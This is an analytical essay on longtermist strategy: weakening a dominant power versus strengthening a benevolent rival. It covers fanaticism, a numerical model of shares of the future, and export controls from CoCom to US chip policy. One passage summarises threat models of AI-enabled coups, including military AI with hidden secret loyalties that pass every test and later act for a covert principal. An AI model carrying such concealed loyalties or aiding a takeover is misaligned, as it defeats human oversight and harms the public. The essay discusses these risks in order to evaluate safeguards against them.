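Fanaticism and malevolence often occur together. The leaders of fanatical movements have almost always had strong malevolent traits, but their followers are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. Many followers would die for the cause, while malevolent people seldom would because they tend to care mainly about themselves. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* warns that neither malevolent nor fanatical actors might improve if humanity took a long time to think about its values before doing anything irreversible. A sadist may still enjoy cruelty after thinking it over, and a fanatic may see the thinking itself as a betrayal. There is therefore less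 hope that these actors will converge with others on moral views, or trade with groups that have different values, than there is for selfish or mistaken actors.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists only three authoritarian states that seem clearly fanatical, namely Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output, so the actor most likely to dominate is probably selfish or mistaken rather than fanatical. But fanatics could do immense harm without dominating, since even 1% of the accessible universe could contain an astronomical amount of suffering. Longtermists should therefore ask who would gain the power a selfish A lost before they try to weaken it. During the Cold War, the United States backed Islamist fighters in Afghanistan to weaken the Soviet Union, and some of them later formed the Taliban and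 al-Qaeda.

The evidence that malevolent leaders cause catastrophes is only suggestive. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had malevolent traits, and all presided over enormous atrocities. But Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. They also say the evidence linking such leaders to wider dangers, such as great-power war, is fairly weak. They argue that the most dangerous individuals have the charm and self-control to hide their malevolence, and that many dictators passed for selfless visionaries. An outsider can therefore learn very little about B's leaders from what they say about their ideals.

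### How far regime type is evidence

Since nobody can inspect a government's values directly, one way to judge a state is by its institutions. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes about 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, about 30% to authoritarian ones and less than 3% to democracies. A plausible reason is that an autocrat who wants total control only has to strengthen machinery he already commands, while an elected leader has to overcome courts, opponents and a public that expects to be free.

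Some autocrats have governed fairly well. Althaus and Baumann mention Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius, among others. But good government under an autocrat depends heavily on one person's character, and a successor may be much worse.

The death figures probably exaggerate how much difference democracy makes. Democracies were rare for much of the period, so their share of the deaths would be small even if they had been as violent as other states. The essay also sorts the deaths by motive, and attributes 69% of them to fanatical actors under all kinds of government. Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their violent beliefs years before they took power and built totalitarian states. A regime's type therefore partly reflects its rulers' values, and democracies look safe partly because fanatics who gained control of them usually destroyed them.

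Avoiding atrocities also falls far short of benevolence in the longtermist sense. Voters choose governments to look after voters, and neither foreigners nor future people can vote. Frequent elections also encourage leaders to focus on the next few years. A, which is indifferent to outsiders and future people, could be a healthy democracy. Its institutions would be better evidence that it would not build death camps than that it would use a galaxy's resources well.

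Treating a state as a single actor is also a problem, because its behaviour need not reflect the goals of anyone in it. The Chinese Communist Party has over 100 million members, but *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* offers a guess that only 5% to 25% are true believers and that most are careerists. In a 2023 analysis, 40% of members believed in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism. Outside pressure on such a state could strengthen its pragmatists or its ideologues, and help for B could go to B's worst faction.

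Governments also change faster than power does. Communists and Nazis together won 13% of the German vote in 1928 and 56% by 1933. Anyone who had strengthened democratic Germany's industry in the 1920s would have strengthened Hitler's Germany a few years later. Governments can also improve, as China's did when it moved from Mao's fanaticism to a pragmatic, though still authoritarian, technocracy. Measures of democracy have declined around the world since about 2004. The essay points to signs of decline in Turkey, Hungary, Israel and India, and to great challenges facing American democracy. A longtermist choosing whom to strengthen therefore needs to forecast what B's government will be like when power becomes permanent, which may be decades away.

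### Bias towards one's own side

Nearly everyone who makes these judgements lives in one of the states concerned. They know their own country's ideals firsthand but know other countries mostly through their conduct, so they are likely to judge their own side too kindly. Someone who believes that their own side is good, that the other is evil, and that the stakes justify almost anything is also very close to the fanaticism described above, even if their aim is to disempower fanatics.

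Outsiders may well disagree about which state is dangerous. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in a campaign against communists, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. The United States also backed coups against elected governments in Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973. An Indonesian or a Chilean might therefore doubt that American dominance was the benevolent option. A count of deaths by regime type would not settle the matter if it attributed deaths only to the governments that did the killing.

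*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that such support conflicted with common American principles. This is a fair defence of the principles, but it is less reassuring about the state, because a longtermist who strengthens a country gives power to the institutions that approved those coups as well as to the principles they conflicted with.

Bias towards one's own side also affects the two strategies differently. Suppose A and B each have supporters who sincerely believe that their side is the better one. If each group destroys 20 units of the other side's power, A is left with 40 units, B with 5 and C with 15. A's share rises from 60% to about 67% and C's from 15% to 25%, while B's falls from 25% to about 8%. If each group instead adds 20 units to its own side, A has 80, B has 45 and C still has 15. A's share falls slightly to 57% and B's rises to 32%. These numbers depend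 on both groups being equally effective, but whenever they are, mutual weakening will hurt the smaller side more. Before sabotaging A, B's supporters should consider what would happen if A's supporters reasoned the same way.

### Whether a favoured actor stays benevolent

Even if B is better than A today, its good conduct may depend on its position. A middle-sized power needs allies and has to worry about what its neighbours will do, and its leaders have to persuade large numbers of citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Dominance would remove the need for allies and the worry about neighbours, and advanced AI could remove the need to persuade citizens. Accordingly, *key characteristics for evaluating future global governance*, which applies Convergence Analysis's framework to possible global authorities, adds stability and scope to the original three factors.

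Power also attracts malevolent people. Althaus and Baumann report evidence that people with dark traits may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, perhaps because they crave power and are good at getting it. If B came to lead the world, its highest offices would become the most coveted on Earth. B would then need much better safeguards against malevolent candidates than it needs today, and there is no reliable test for malevolence yet.

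*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a small group might use AI to take over even a mature democracy. Coups almost never happen in such countries, largely because seizing power requires the cooperation of many people who can refuse. Large projects have also needed many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. If AI systems could do the work instead, a few people could run a country or overthrow its government without persuading anyone else.

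The most direct route is through automated armed forces. A government might train military AI systems to obey the head of state rather than the law, and the head of state could then order them to carry out a coup. A company or a foreign power could build in secret loyalties, so that the systems behaved normally in every test and later acted on its behalf. A group with a large advantage in hacking could disable or take over many systems at once. The force would not have to be big. In several past coups, a few battalions succeeded because they persuaded the rest of the army to stay out.

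A takeover could also happen without soldiers. Governments currently have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and educated, since they then produce more and pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most of the government's revenue, this reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but change could be so rapid that voting every few years had little effect. People might also rely on AI systems controlled by a few companies for news and advice, and so fail to notice what was happening.

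One imagined scenario in the guide illustrates a danger of strengthening a democracy. An American company called Apex AI makes a breakthrough in 2029. The American government fears that China will overtake the United States, so it places all the country's AI development under a single secret council and gives Apex three of the nine seats. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other nations have stagnated, and Apex's systems quietly steer every major decision. The United States has pulled ahead of its rivals, as the strategy intended, but power has passed to a handful of executives, who were able to concentrate it because of the fear of a rival.

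80,000 Hours does not treat this outcome as inevitable. Progress might be slow enough for competitors to catch up, and AI might help citizens monitor their governments. The most powerful people today also have good reason to stop their rivals from taking everything. But only a few dozen people were working on the problem when 80,000 Hours published the guide, and nobody yet knew which countermeasures would work.

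Proposed safeguards try to make AI systems less useful to plotters and to spread control of them widely. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* summarises proposals by Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, which include written rules that forbid AI systems to help with coups, even on the orders of company executives or officials. Developers would publish these rules, inspectors would check the systems for secret loyalties, and companies would improve their security and share access to their best systems more widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across several democratic countries, so that no single government or company controls them all. Forethought also suggests making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. An expiry date would oblige a B that had taken the lead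 in an emergency to ask for its authority again.

Most of these safeguards have to be in place before anybody needs them, because people in authority can remove inconvenient limits once they are strong enough. Several also put B at a disadvantage against A, since sharing access makes theft easier and dividing a project among several countries may slow it down. Longtermists who strengthen B would therefore do well to make their help conditional on such limits while B still needs it.

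### Whether unequal power is dangerous in itself

Some critics consider the search for a benevolent actor misguided, because any actor's values can change. No method can guarantee that a powerful, kind state or AI will still be kind in a century. To keep it kind, other people would have to be able to influence it against its will, and that ability is a form of power. On this view, keeping the strong benevolent is the same task as spreading power out. Supporters point to the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism, which they attribute more to a gross imbalance of strength than to fanatical belief.

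Their opponents reply that dominance has sometimes meant peace. From about 1990 to 2015, the United States had a larger lead over its rivals than any other state in modern history, and wars between states were rare. When one side is overwhelmingly strong, the weaker side usually gives in or loses quickly, whereas evenly matched rivals may fight long and destructive wars. According to this argument, the values of the strongest state matter most, since a fanatical regime with the same lead might have committed genocide.

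One 25-year period cannot show whether parity or dominance generally prevents war, and this one included the genocide in Rwanda and the invasion of Iraq. More importantly for longtermists, the United States never had the kind of power a dominant actor would have. Russia kept its nuclear weapons, North Korea kept its regime, and American leaders still had to win elections. Others could partly check the United States, so the period is little evidence of how a state would behave if nobody could check it.

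The critics assume too quickly that spreading power means balancing states against each other. Courts, voters and a free press can restrain B's leaders even if no foreign government can. Power might be more divided in a world led by a B with strong internal checks than in a world split evenly between two dictators. But AI could weaken these internal checks by making soldiers, officials and taxpayers unnecessary. The more likely this seems, the stronger the case for keeping some power outside B as well, even in the hands of less admirable states.

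### Longtermists as seekers of power

People who propose to redistribute power can face the same suspicion. OllieRodriguez (2023), in *Longtermists are perceived as power-seeking*, worries that when longtermists say "we" should influence the long-term future, other people take "we" to mean a small, wealthy and well-educated group. OllieRodriguez believes that longtermists mean everyone and do not regard gaining power as a core goal.

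Several commenters on the post thought the suspicion was partly fair. David Mathers pointed to plans for a "pivotal act", in which a small group would use advanced AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous version. He compared the promise to hand control back afterwards with Lenin's belief that the state would eventually wither away. Another commenter cited the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's attempt to get his preferred candidates elected to the US Congress. One commenter defended longtermism by saying that most political ideologies involve seeking power at some point, since even conservatives need enough of it to preserve what they value.

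It is unclear how widespread the suspicion is. Jamie Harris read 334 answers from British teenagers asked for their strongest objection to one of two videos on longtermist themes, and did not remember this suspicion coming up much. But the instructions were to focus on the videos' core arguments, which may have discouraged complaints about the people making them.

Anyone who tries to move power from A to B is trying to influence who rules, even if they want no office for themselves. They may be mistaken about B, and they may have friends or careers that depend on its success. Their critics may have similar motives. One commenter noted that people on the losing side have good reason to appeal to fair procedure, and that nobody can tell whether they will still care about it after they win. B's respect for limits on power is similarly hard to test, because B is the weaker side and benefits from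 those limits.

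## A model for comparing the two strategies

Either strategy could improve how the future is divided while making catastrophe more likely. Comparing these effects requires a common unit. *Beyond Existential Risk* provides one by splitting the long-run value of an action into two parts.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

The comparison starts from a baseline in which people simply waste the time or money they control. Let P0 be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe in that baseline, and K0 the expected value of the future if they do avoid it. Let P1 and K1 be the same quantities if people act. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, the action's impact is

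P1 × K1 − P0 × K0 = (P1 − P0) × K0 + P1 × (K1 − K0).

MacAskill and Assadi call (P1 − P0) × K0 the action's existential impact, meaning the value it adds by changing the chance of catastrophe. They call P1 × (K1 − K0) its trajectory impact, meaning the value it adds by changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Trajectory impact uses P1 rather than P0 because a better future has value only if humanity survives, and P1 is the chance of survival given the action.

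The world government described earlier, which MacAskill and Assadi call Strong World Government, shows how the two parts can conflict. If a surviving future without it has a value of 1, ending the 1% risk of extinction from bioweapons has an existential impact of (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, and the permanent 5% loss of value has a trajectory impact of 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so forming the government is a mistake. If bioweapons carried a 10% risk of extinction, the existential impact would be 0.10 and the total would be 0.05, so forming the government would be worthwhile. The two impacts cancel out at a risk of 5%.

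Weakening a dominant actor or strengthening its rivals may involve the opposite trade, with a positive trajectory impact and a negative existential impact.

The comparison depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the *Better Futures* essays, which sets out the product of Surviving and Flourishing in full, defines it as a near-total loss of value. On its scale, a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go is worth 100%, and a near-total loss is a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. By this standard, permanent rule by a state that achieved 10% of what was possible would not be a catastrophe. Most of the harm a mediocre dominant actor could do would therefore count as a loss of Flourishing.

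### Adding shares

None of these formulas says who owns the future. The model below adds shares to them. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, and not a published result:

V = S × A

V is the expected value of the future, and S is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. A, which in this section no longer names a country, is the average value of the future's resources if humanity avoids such a catastrophe. It equals each actor's share of the future times the value that actor would produce per unit of share, summed over all actors. A value of 1 means the best feasible use of resources, and 0 means a worthless one.

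Suppose S is 0.9 and three actors divide the future as follows. The shares differ slightly from those in the earlier example.

| Actor | Share | Value per share | Contribution to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant actor | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Benevolent rival | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Third party | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.33 |

A is therefore 0.33, and V is 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.297. The benevolent rival owns less than a third of the future but produces nearly three quarters of its value.

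A future under the dominant actor could have a value of 0.1 and still contain far more joy and freedom than humanity has ever known, because the scale measures futures against the best feasible one. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that this kind of comparison can make very good futures sound barren.

If the dominant actor loses one percentage point of share (0.01) to the benevolent rival, A rises by 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.007. If the third party gets it instead, A rises by 0.01 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.002. If it goes to a newcomer who does nothing worthwhile with it, A falls by 0.001, because the dominant actor was producing some value with it. The benefit of taking a given amount of share from an actor depends entirely on the gap between that actor's value and the recipient's.

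Neither strategy would normally move share so neatly. Suppose that the actors have 60, 30 and 10 units of power and that shares of the future follow shares of power. As in the earlier example, weakening the dominant actor also helps the third party, while strengthening the benevolent rival takes share from the third party. If weakening reduces the dominant actor's share by one point, the benevolent rival gains three quarters of that point and A rises by about 0.0058. If strengthening the rival reduces the dominant actor's share by the same amount, A rises by about 0.0078.

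In a world with 100 units of power, destroying one unit that belongs to an actor of value v raises A by about (A − v)/100, and adding one unit to such an actor raises A by about (v − A)/100. Destroying a unit of the dominant actor's power therefore adds 0.0023 to A, while giving the benevolent rival another unit adds 0.0047, about twice as much. Destruction adds less because the dominant actor holds 60% of the world's power, which keeps the average closer to its own value of 0.1 than to the rival's 0.8.

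The rule can also favour weakening, for example against a small, cruel state with a value of −1 in a world where A is 0.5. Destroying one of its units adds 0.015, while adding a unit to a rival of value 0.8 adds only 0.003. So on these assumptions, the case for weakening is strongest against actors that are much worse than average and, unlike a dominant actor, too small to have dragged the average down.

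In the main example, a unit of sabotage achieves half as much as a unit of growth, but if it cost a tenth as much, weakening would achieve more for the same money.

### How much risk a transfer is worth

So far S has stayed at 0.9. Suppose instead that moving one point of share from the dominant actor to the benevolent rival also raises the chance of catastrophe. The transfer lifts A from 0.33 to 0.337, and it breaks even when the new chance of survival, multiplied by 0.337, equals the original 0.297. That chance is about 0.881. The transfer is therefore worth at most about 1.9 percentage points of S. In general, the largest loss of S worth accepting is

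S × (gain in A) ÷ (A + gain in A).

If the transfer lowered S by only one percentage point, its existential impact would be −0.01 × 0.33 = −0.0033 and its trajectory impact would be 0.89 × 0.007 = 0.0062, a net gain of about 0.0029. If the third party received the point of share instead, the transfer would be worthwhile only if it lowered S by less than about half a percentage point, so the same one-point loss would make it a mistake.

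The limit depends heavily on how good the dominant actor is. Suppose its value is 0.7, so that it would use resources nearly as well as its rival. A is then 0.69. Moving a point of share to the rival adds only 0.001 to A, so the transfer is worth at most about 0.13 points of S. This is roughly a fourteenth of the earlier limit, because the gain from the transfer is one-seventh as large and survival, which now leads to a better future, is worth about twice as much.

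With the dominant actor at 0.7, weakening it does slight harm even if the danger of catastrophe does not change, lowering A by about 0.0003. For each point the dominant actor loses, the benevolent rival gains 0.75 points and uses them a little better, but the third party gains 0.25 points and uses them much worse. Strengthening the benevolent rival still helps slightly. Someone who thinks the dominant actor is decent but imperfect might therefore support its better rivals and oppose any attempt to weaken it.

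Large transfers justify less risk per point than small ones, because each improvement makes survival more valuable. Moving 20 points of share to the benevolent rival would raise A to 0.47 and justify losing up to about 27 points of S. That is less than the 38 points implied by a rate of 1.9 per point, but it is still an appalling risk. In the extreme case, giving the benevolent rival the whole future would raise A to 0.8 and break even if the chance of survival fell to 37%, which means a 63% chance of catastrophe.

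Few people would accept this gamble, and the model gives no reason to think they are irrational. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse considers a similar worry about strategies that centralise power in the hope that its holder decides well. He separates the question of which action has the highest expected value from the question of which is right. Roughly speaking, consequentialists think the two questions have the same answer. Others can accept every number in the model and still refuse to stake billions of lives on a small chance of success. Moorhouse also hopes that aiming for a great future and modestly improving the likely one will mostly require the same actions. He notes that concentrated power looks bad on both approaches.

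### When the dominant actor has negative value

Some futures are worse than an empty universe. If the dominant actor would fill much of its share with suffering, its value per share is negative. The table shows how this affects the transfer of one point to the benevolent rival if nothing else changes.

| Dominant actor's value | A before the transfer | Gain in A | Most S the transfer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
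| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 0.13 points |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.004 | 0.7 points |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.007 | 1.9 points |
| −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.010 | 5.6 points |
| −0.4 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 26 points |
| −0.5 | −0.03 | 0.013 | No limit |

The gain in A grows steadily down the table, but the acceptable risk grows much faster. As A approaches zero, survival is worth almost nothing on this measure, so almost any danger looks acceptable in exchange for a better division. Once the dominant actor's value falls below −0.45, A is negative. A higher chance of survival then lowers V, and a catastrophe that ended everything would count as an improvement. Forethought avoids this problem by assuming that Flourishing is positive. Moorhouse acknowledges in the thread that the *Better Futures* essays do not discuss negative futures, and says this is not because he and MacAskill think such futures are very unlikely or can be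 ignored.

There are several reasons not to act on the formula at this point. The result depends on a number that nobody can measure. Changing the dominant actor's value from −0.4 to −0.5 changes survival from good to bad, and no study of a government could justify that much precision about what its successors would do with a galaxy. If many groups made their own estimates and each could act alone, the most pessimistic group would decide for everyone. An error would also be permanent, whereas a surviving civilisation could still discover that it had been too pessimistic, and perhaps reform.

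The formula also assumes that a catastrophe leaves nothing behind. A real attempt to cause one would be monstrous, and it would probably fail to kill everyone. The survivors could be more frightened and ruthless than before, and more willing to accept a cruel ruler. Even human extinction might not leave the universe empty. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, and Forethought estimates perhaps a 50% chance that aliens would settle this region of space if nothing from Earth did. Nobody knows whether either would cause less suffering than humanity.

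Expected value is not all of morality, either. MacAskill writes that the *Better Futures* essays do not claim people should always maximise the good regardless of the means. Most moral views strictly forbid killing people to prevent harms that others might cause later, and many consequentialists support this prohibition because societies without it tend to go badly.

But improving the division of the future is still worthwhile when A is negative. Moving a point of share from an actor at −0.5 to one at 0.8 raises V if S stays the same. People who disagree about whether the future will be good overall can still agree on such a transfer if it is peaceful.

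### Suffering-focused weighing

Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Their supporters often work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). MacAskill points out that s-risks affect Flourishing rather than Surviving in Forethought's framework, so they would enter the share model through A.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, preventing extinction is good on such a view only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering is greater than the rate at which one would trade happiness against suffering. Someone who thinks a unit of suffering outweighs five units of happiness should therefore favor preventing extinction only if they expect the future to contain more than five times as much happiness as suffering.

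Applying this test to the share model means dividing each actor's value into good and bad parts. The figures below are again invented, and each actor's net value is unchanged.

| Actor | Share | Good per share | Bad per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant actor | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Benevolent rival | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Third party | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The whole future then contains 0.368 units of good and 0.038 units of bad, a ratio of nearly ten to one. If both count equally, A is 0.33 as before. Allowing for moral uncertainty, MacAskill personally estimates that bads such as suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. A is 0.216 at a weight of four and −0.012 at a weight of ten. Two people at opposite ends of this range could therefore agree about everything the three actors would do but disagree about whether the result was better than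 nothing.

Both would still favour the benevolent rival. Moving a point of share to it from the dominant actor adds 0.0082 at a weight of four and 0.0106 at a weight of ten, compared with 0.007 when goods and bads count equally. But they would change their minds about the worthless newcomer. At a weight of ten, the dominant actor's value is −0.35, so it is better for a point of share to produce nothing than to stay with that actor. Suffering-focused longtermists thus have more reason than others to support weakening the dominant actor in ways that leave resources unused, provided this does not lead to conflict or pass power to someone crueller.

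They do not conclude that they should welcome extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery where some prizes are horrific. It recommends keeping the number of tickets with those prizes as low as possible and cooperating closely with people who work to prevent extinction. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* adds that removing the worst prizes raises the average value of the tickets humanity already holds, whether or not anyone wants more. In the share model, this means trying to raise A and leaving S alone. Cooperation is practical as well as decent, since a small movement that tried to lower everyone else's chance of survival would make enemies of nearly everybody, including the people best placed to help prevent suffering.

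How much attention s-risks deserve depends partly on how likely they are. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* argues that preventing intense suffering is a high enough priority on many moral views to make it a robust cause under moral uncertainty. It also says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. MacAskill suspects that improving good futures is generally the higher priority, because he expects bad outcomes to be rarer than missed opportunities for good and s-risks to be hard to reduce, but he says he is far from certain.

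### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out how actors would react. A dominant actor that loses a point of share will try to regain it. If it recovers half, the gain in A falls to 0.0035 and the transfer is then worth at most about 0.9 points of S, although the danger from the original confrontation may be just as large. The model also does not estimate how each strategy would change S in practice.

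The model also leaves out destroyed resources, because shares add up to one whatever the total. If a struggle permanently wasted about 2% of civilisation's usable resources, the loss would cancel the gain from moving one point to the benevolent rival. The damage would need lasting effects, such as a delay that put distant galaxies out of reach or weapons that made star systems unusable. Ruined factories alone would not cause such a loss, since people can rebuild them and nearly all long-run resources are in space.

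The actors' values may change under pressure, and the model's result is very sensitive to such changes. The dominant actor still has 59% of the future after the transfer, so if the pressure made it slightly harsher, lowering its value from 0.1 to 0.088, the whole gain would disappear. A fall in the benevolent rival's value from 0.8 to about 0.777, perhaps because it suspended elections to fight a long contest, would also cancel the gain. The same sensitivity makes persuasion attractive, because raising the dominant actor's value from 0.1 to 0.112 would do as much good as taking a point of its share, and might not frighten anyone.

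Every input is uncertain, including the judgement that the rival is benevolent. If the rival's value is either 0.8 or −0.5, even a risk-free transfer is worth making only if the probability that its value is 0.8 is above about 46%. The dominant actor's value is uncertain too. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, the limit on acceptable risk is 0.7 points of S. Averaging the limits for the two cases would give 1.0 point, which is too high because more is at stake if the dominant actor is good.

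S and A may also depend on each other. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with 19% Flourishing and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with 1% Flourishing and a 38% risk. Average Flourishing is 10%. But a world saved from catastrophe has a 95% chance of being badly run, so its expected Flourishing is only 1.9%. On these numbers, raising the chance of survival does about a fifth as much good as the 10% average would suggest. MacAskill adds that, on some moral views, the saved worlds could even have negative value on average, because threats and mass suffering may be more likely in dangerous worlds.

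A similar discount could apply to risks that a strategy creates. If the added catastrophes happened mostly in worlds that would have turned out badly anyway, and those worlds were worth a fifth of the average, the transfer in the main example would justify losing up to about 8.6 points of S instead of 1.9. But a struggle between great powers could be just as likely to ruin a well-run world, in which case there would be no discount and the limit would still be 1.9 points.

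## Weakening a dominant actor

The share model measured the effect of removing a unit of a dominant actor's power but did not cover how to remove it. Governments can, in rising order of force, deny an adversary technology, impose economic sanctions, sabotage its projects, or go to war before it grows stronger. These methods differ in what they require, how the target can respond, and who gains the power it loses.

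### Denying technology

A government can deny an adversary technology by banning its own firms from selling it and persuading other suppliers to do the same. This delays the target's new capabilities but doesn't remove the ones it already has. It works only if the suppliers control nearly all of the supply and catch most smugglers, and if the delay lasts long enough to matter. A determined target can steal the technology, buy it through intermediaries, develop substitutes, or withhold something the suppliers need.

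*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models when a leading country should block a technology transfer to a laggard. Each country splits its resources between guns and butter. If peace holds, each consumes its own butter and the guns are useless. If conflict breaks out, they fight over all the butter, and their guns determine how much each gets. Better technology in the laggard therefore means there is more butter to fight over, but it also leads both countries to build more guns.

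An example with invented numbers shows how these effects can combine. Suppose that conflict is certain and that each country's share of the butter equals its share of the guns. The leader can make 100 units of guns and butter in total, and the laggard 16. The laggard does best by making only guns, and the leader's best reply is to make about 27 guns, which leaves it with about 46 units of butter after the fight. If new technology raised the laggard's capacity to 33, it would still make only guns, and the leader would end up with 33 units of butter. But if the laggard could absorb everything the leader knows and reach 100, each country would make 50 guns and end up with 50 units of butter.

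In this example, the leader ends up with more butter only if a transfer raises the laggard's capacity above about 83 units, so it should block any transfer that would leave the laggard below that level. Camacho and colleagues conclude more generally that a leader has reason to block transfers when the technological gap is large, peace is insecure and the laggard has limited ability to absorb advanced technology. Data on cross-border patents from 1995 to 2018 fit this prediction, although patents are a rough measure of technology transfer and the study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. The model also includes only each country's own interests. A selfish leader and a benevolent one would block the same transfers, so a government's export controls are not evidence that it would use its lead well.

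### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

The longest test of denial is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it from 1949 to 1994 to keep the Soviet bloc from getting military technology and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for policy towards China, describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement". Members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods, which included computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery.

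A great deal of Western technology reached the Soviet Union despite the embargo. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained some 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Members of the embargo also granted one another exceptions, which reached thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. In the most notorious breach, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Suppliers that obeyed an embargo risked losing customers to those that didn't. Toshiba had earlier refused to sell, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar machines.

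Estimates of how far the Soviets lagged in electronics vary widely, and even an agreed figure would not show how much of the lag CoCom caused, because nobody knows how far behind they would have been without it. The official who directed the Pentagon's export controls thought in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. But a 1986 CIA report, described in AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind. The CIA was usually pessimistic about export controls, because Washington often failed to get other countries to join and the Soviets usually found substitutes within their own bloc.

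*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. Soviet managers had to meet production quotas, which they could miss if they tried out new machinery. Technology also advanced while engineers copied what they had bought or stolen. Managers at one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* adds that Soviet organisations competed with one another for restricted computers, which limited what the country gained from them.

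CoCom appears to have been most successful in industries where the Soviet Union was already bad at using the technology it acquired, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to weaken a strong and capable actor. A nuclear power can also destroy a civilisation without the best chips, and the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades despite CoCom.

### American controls on chips for China

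Since 2018, the United States has used export controls against China, first against particular firms such as Huawei and then, from 2022, against the Chinese semiconductor industry as a whole. These controls reverse the situation in the three-actor example, because the United States leads in AI and is restraining a follower. They might prevent China from becoming dominant, but they do not weaken an actor that is already dominant, and they help preserve America's lead.

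Suppose that C, the third power in that example, would grow from 15 units to 25 if it could buy A's technology. A's share would then fall from 60% to about 55%, and B's from 25% to about 23%. Refusing to sell protects both shares, but A gets more than two thirds of the benefit. Longtermists should welcome the refusal only if C would use the extra power worse than A and B would on average. Their view of the chip controls should likewise depend on how they expect both governments to behave.

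Officials in the Biden administration described their policy as a "small yard" of critical technologies behind a "high fence", but the yard has grown several times. In October 2023, the administration lowered the performance thresholds that chipmakers had designed around and required licences for exports to another 43 countries, many of which had seen suspicious rises in chip trade. In December 2024, it added high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI systems need, and 24 types of manufacturing equipment. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, such growth is typical because civilian and military technologies are hard to separate, every foreign-policy crisis creates demands for new restrictions, and politicians compete to look tough. A longer list of controlled technologies is harder to enforce, and allied firms lose more sales.

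China also has more ways to retaliate than the Soviet Union did, and it can use this leverage to regain some of the technology that others deny it. The whole Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It also supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and graphite. In April 2025, the Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. By August it was allowing sales again, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals.

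### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, wants tighter controls. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) presents two scenarios for the year 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, Chinese companies have almost caught up, and the Chinese Communist Party uses their models for repression, hacking and military power. The paper says only that the 12-to-24-month lead "may be possible" if governments act soon.

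The argument rests mainly on computing power, or compute. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also argues that compute advantages compound, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods sooner. China began its large state chipmaking programmes years before the export controls, so in Anthropic's view the controls did not provoke them.

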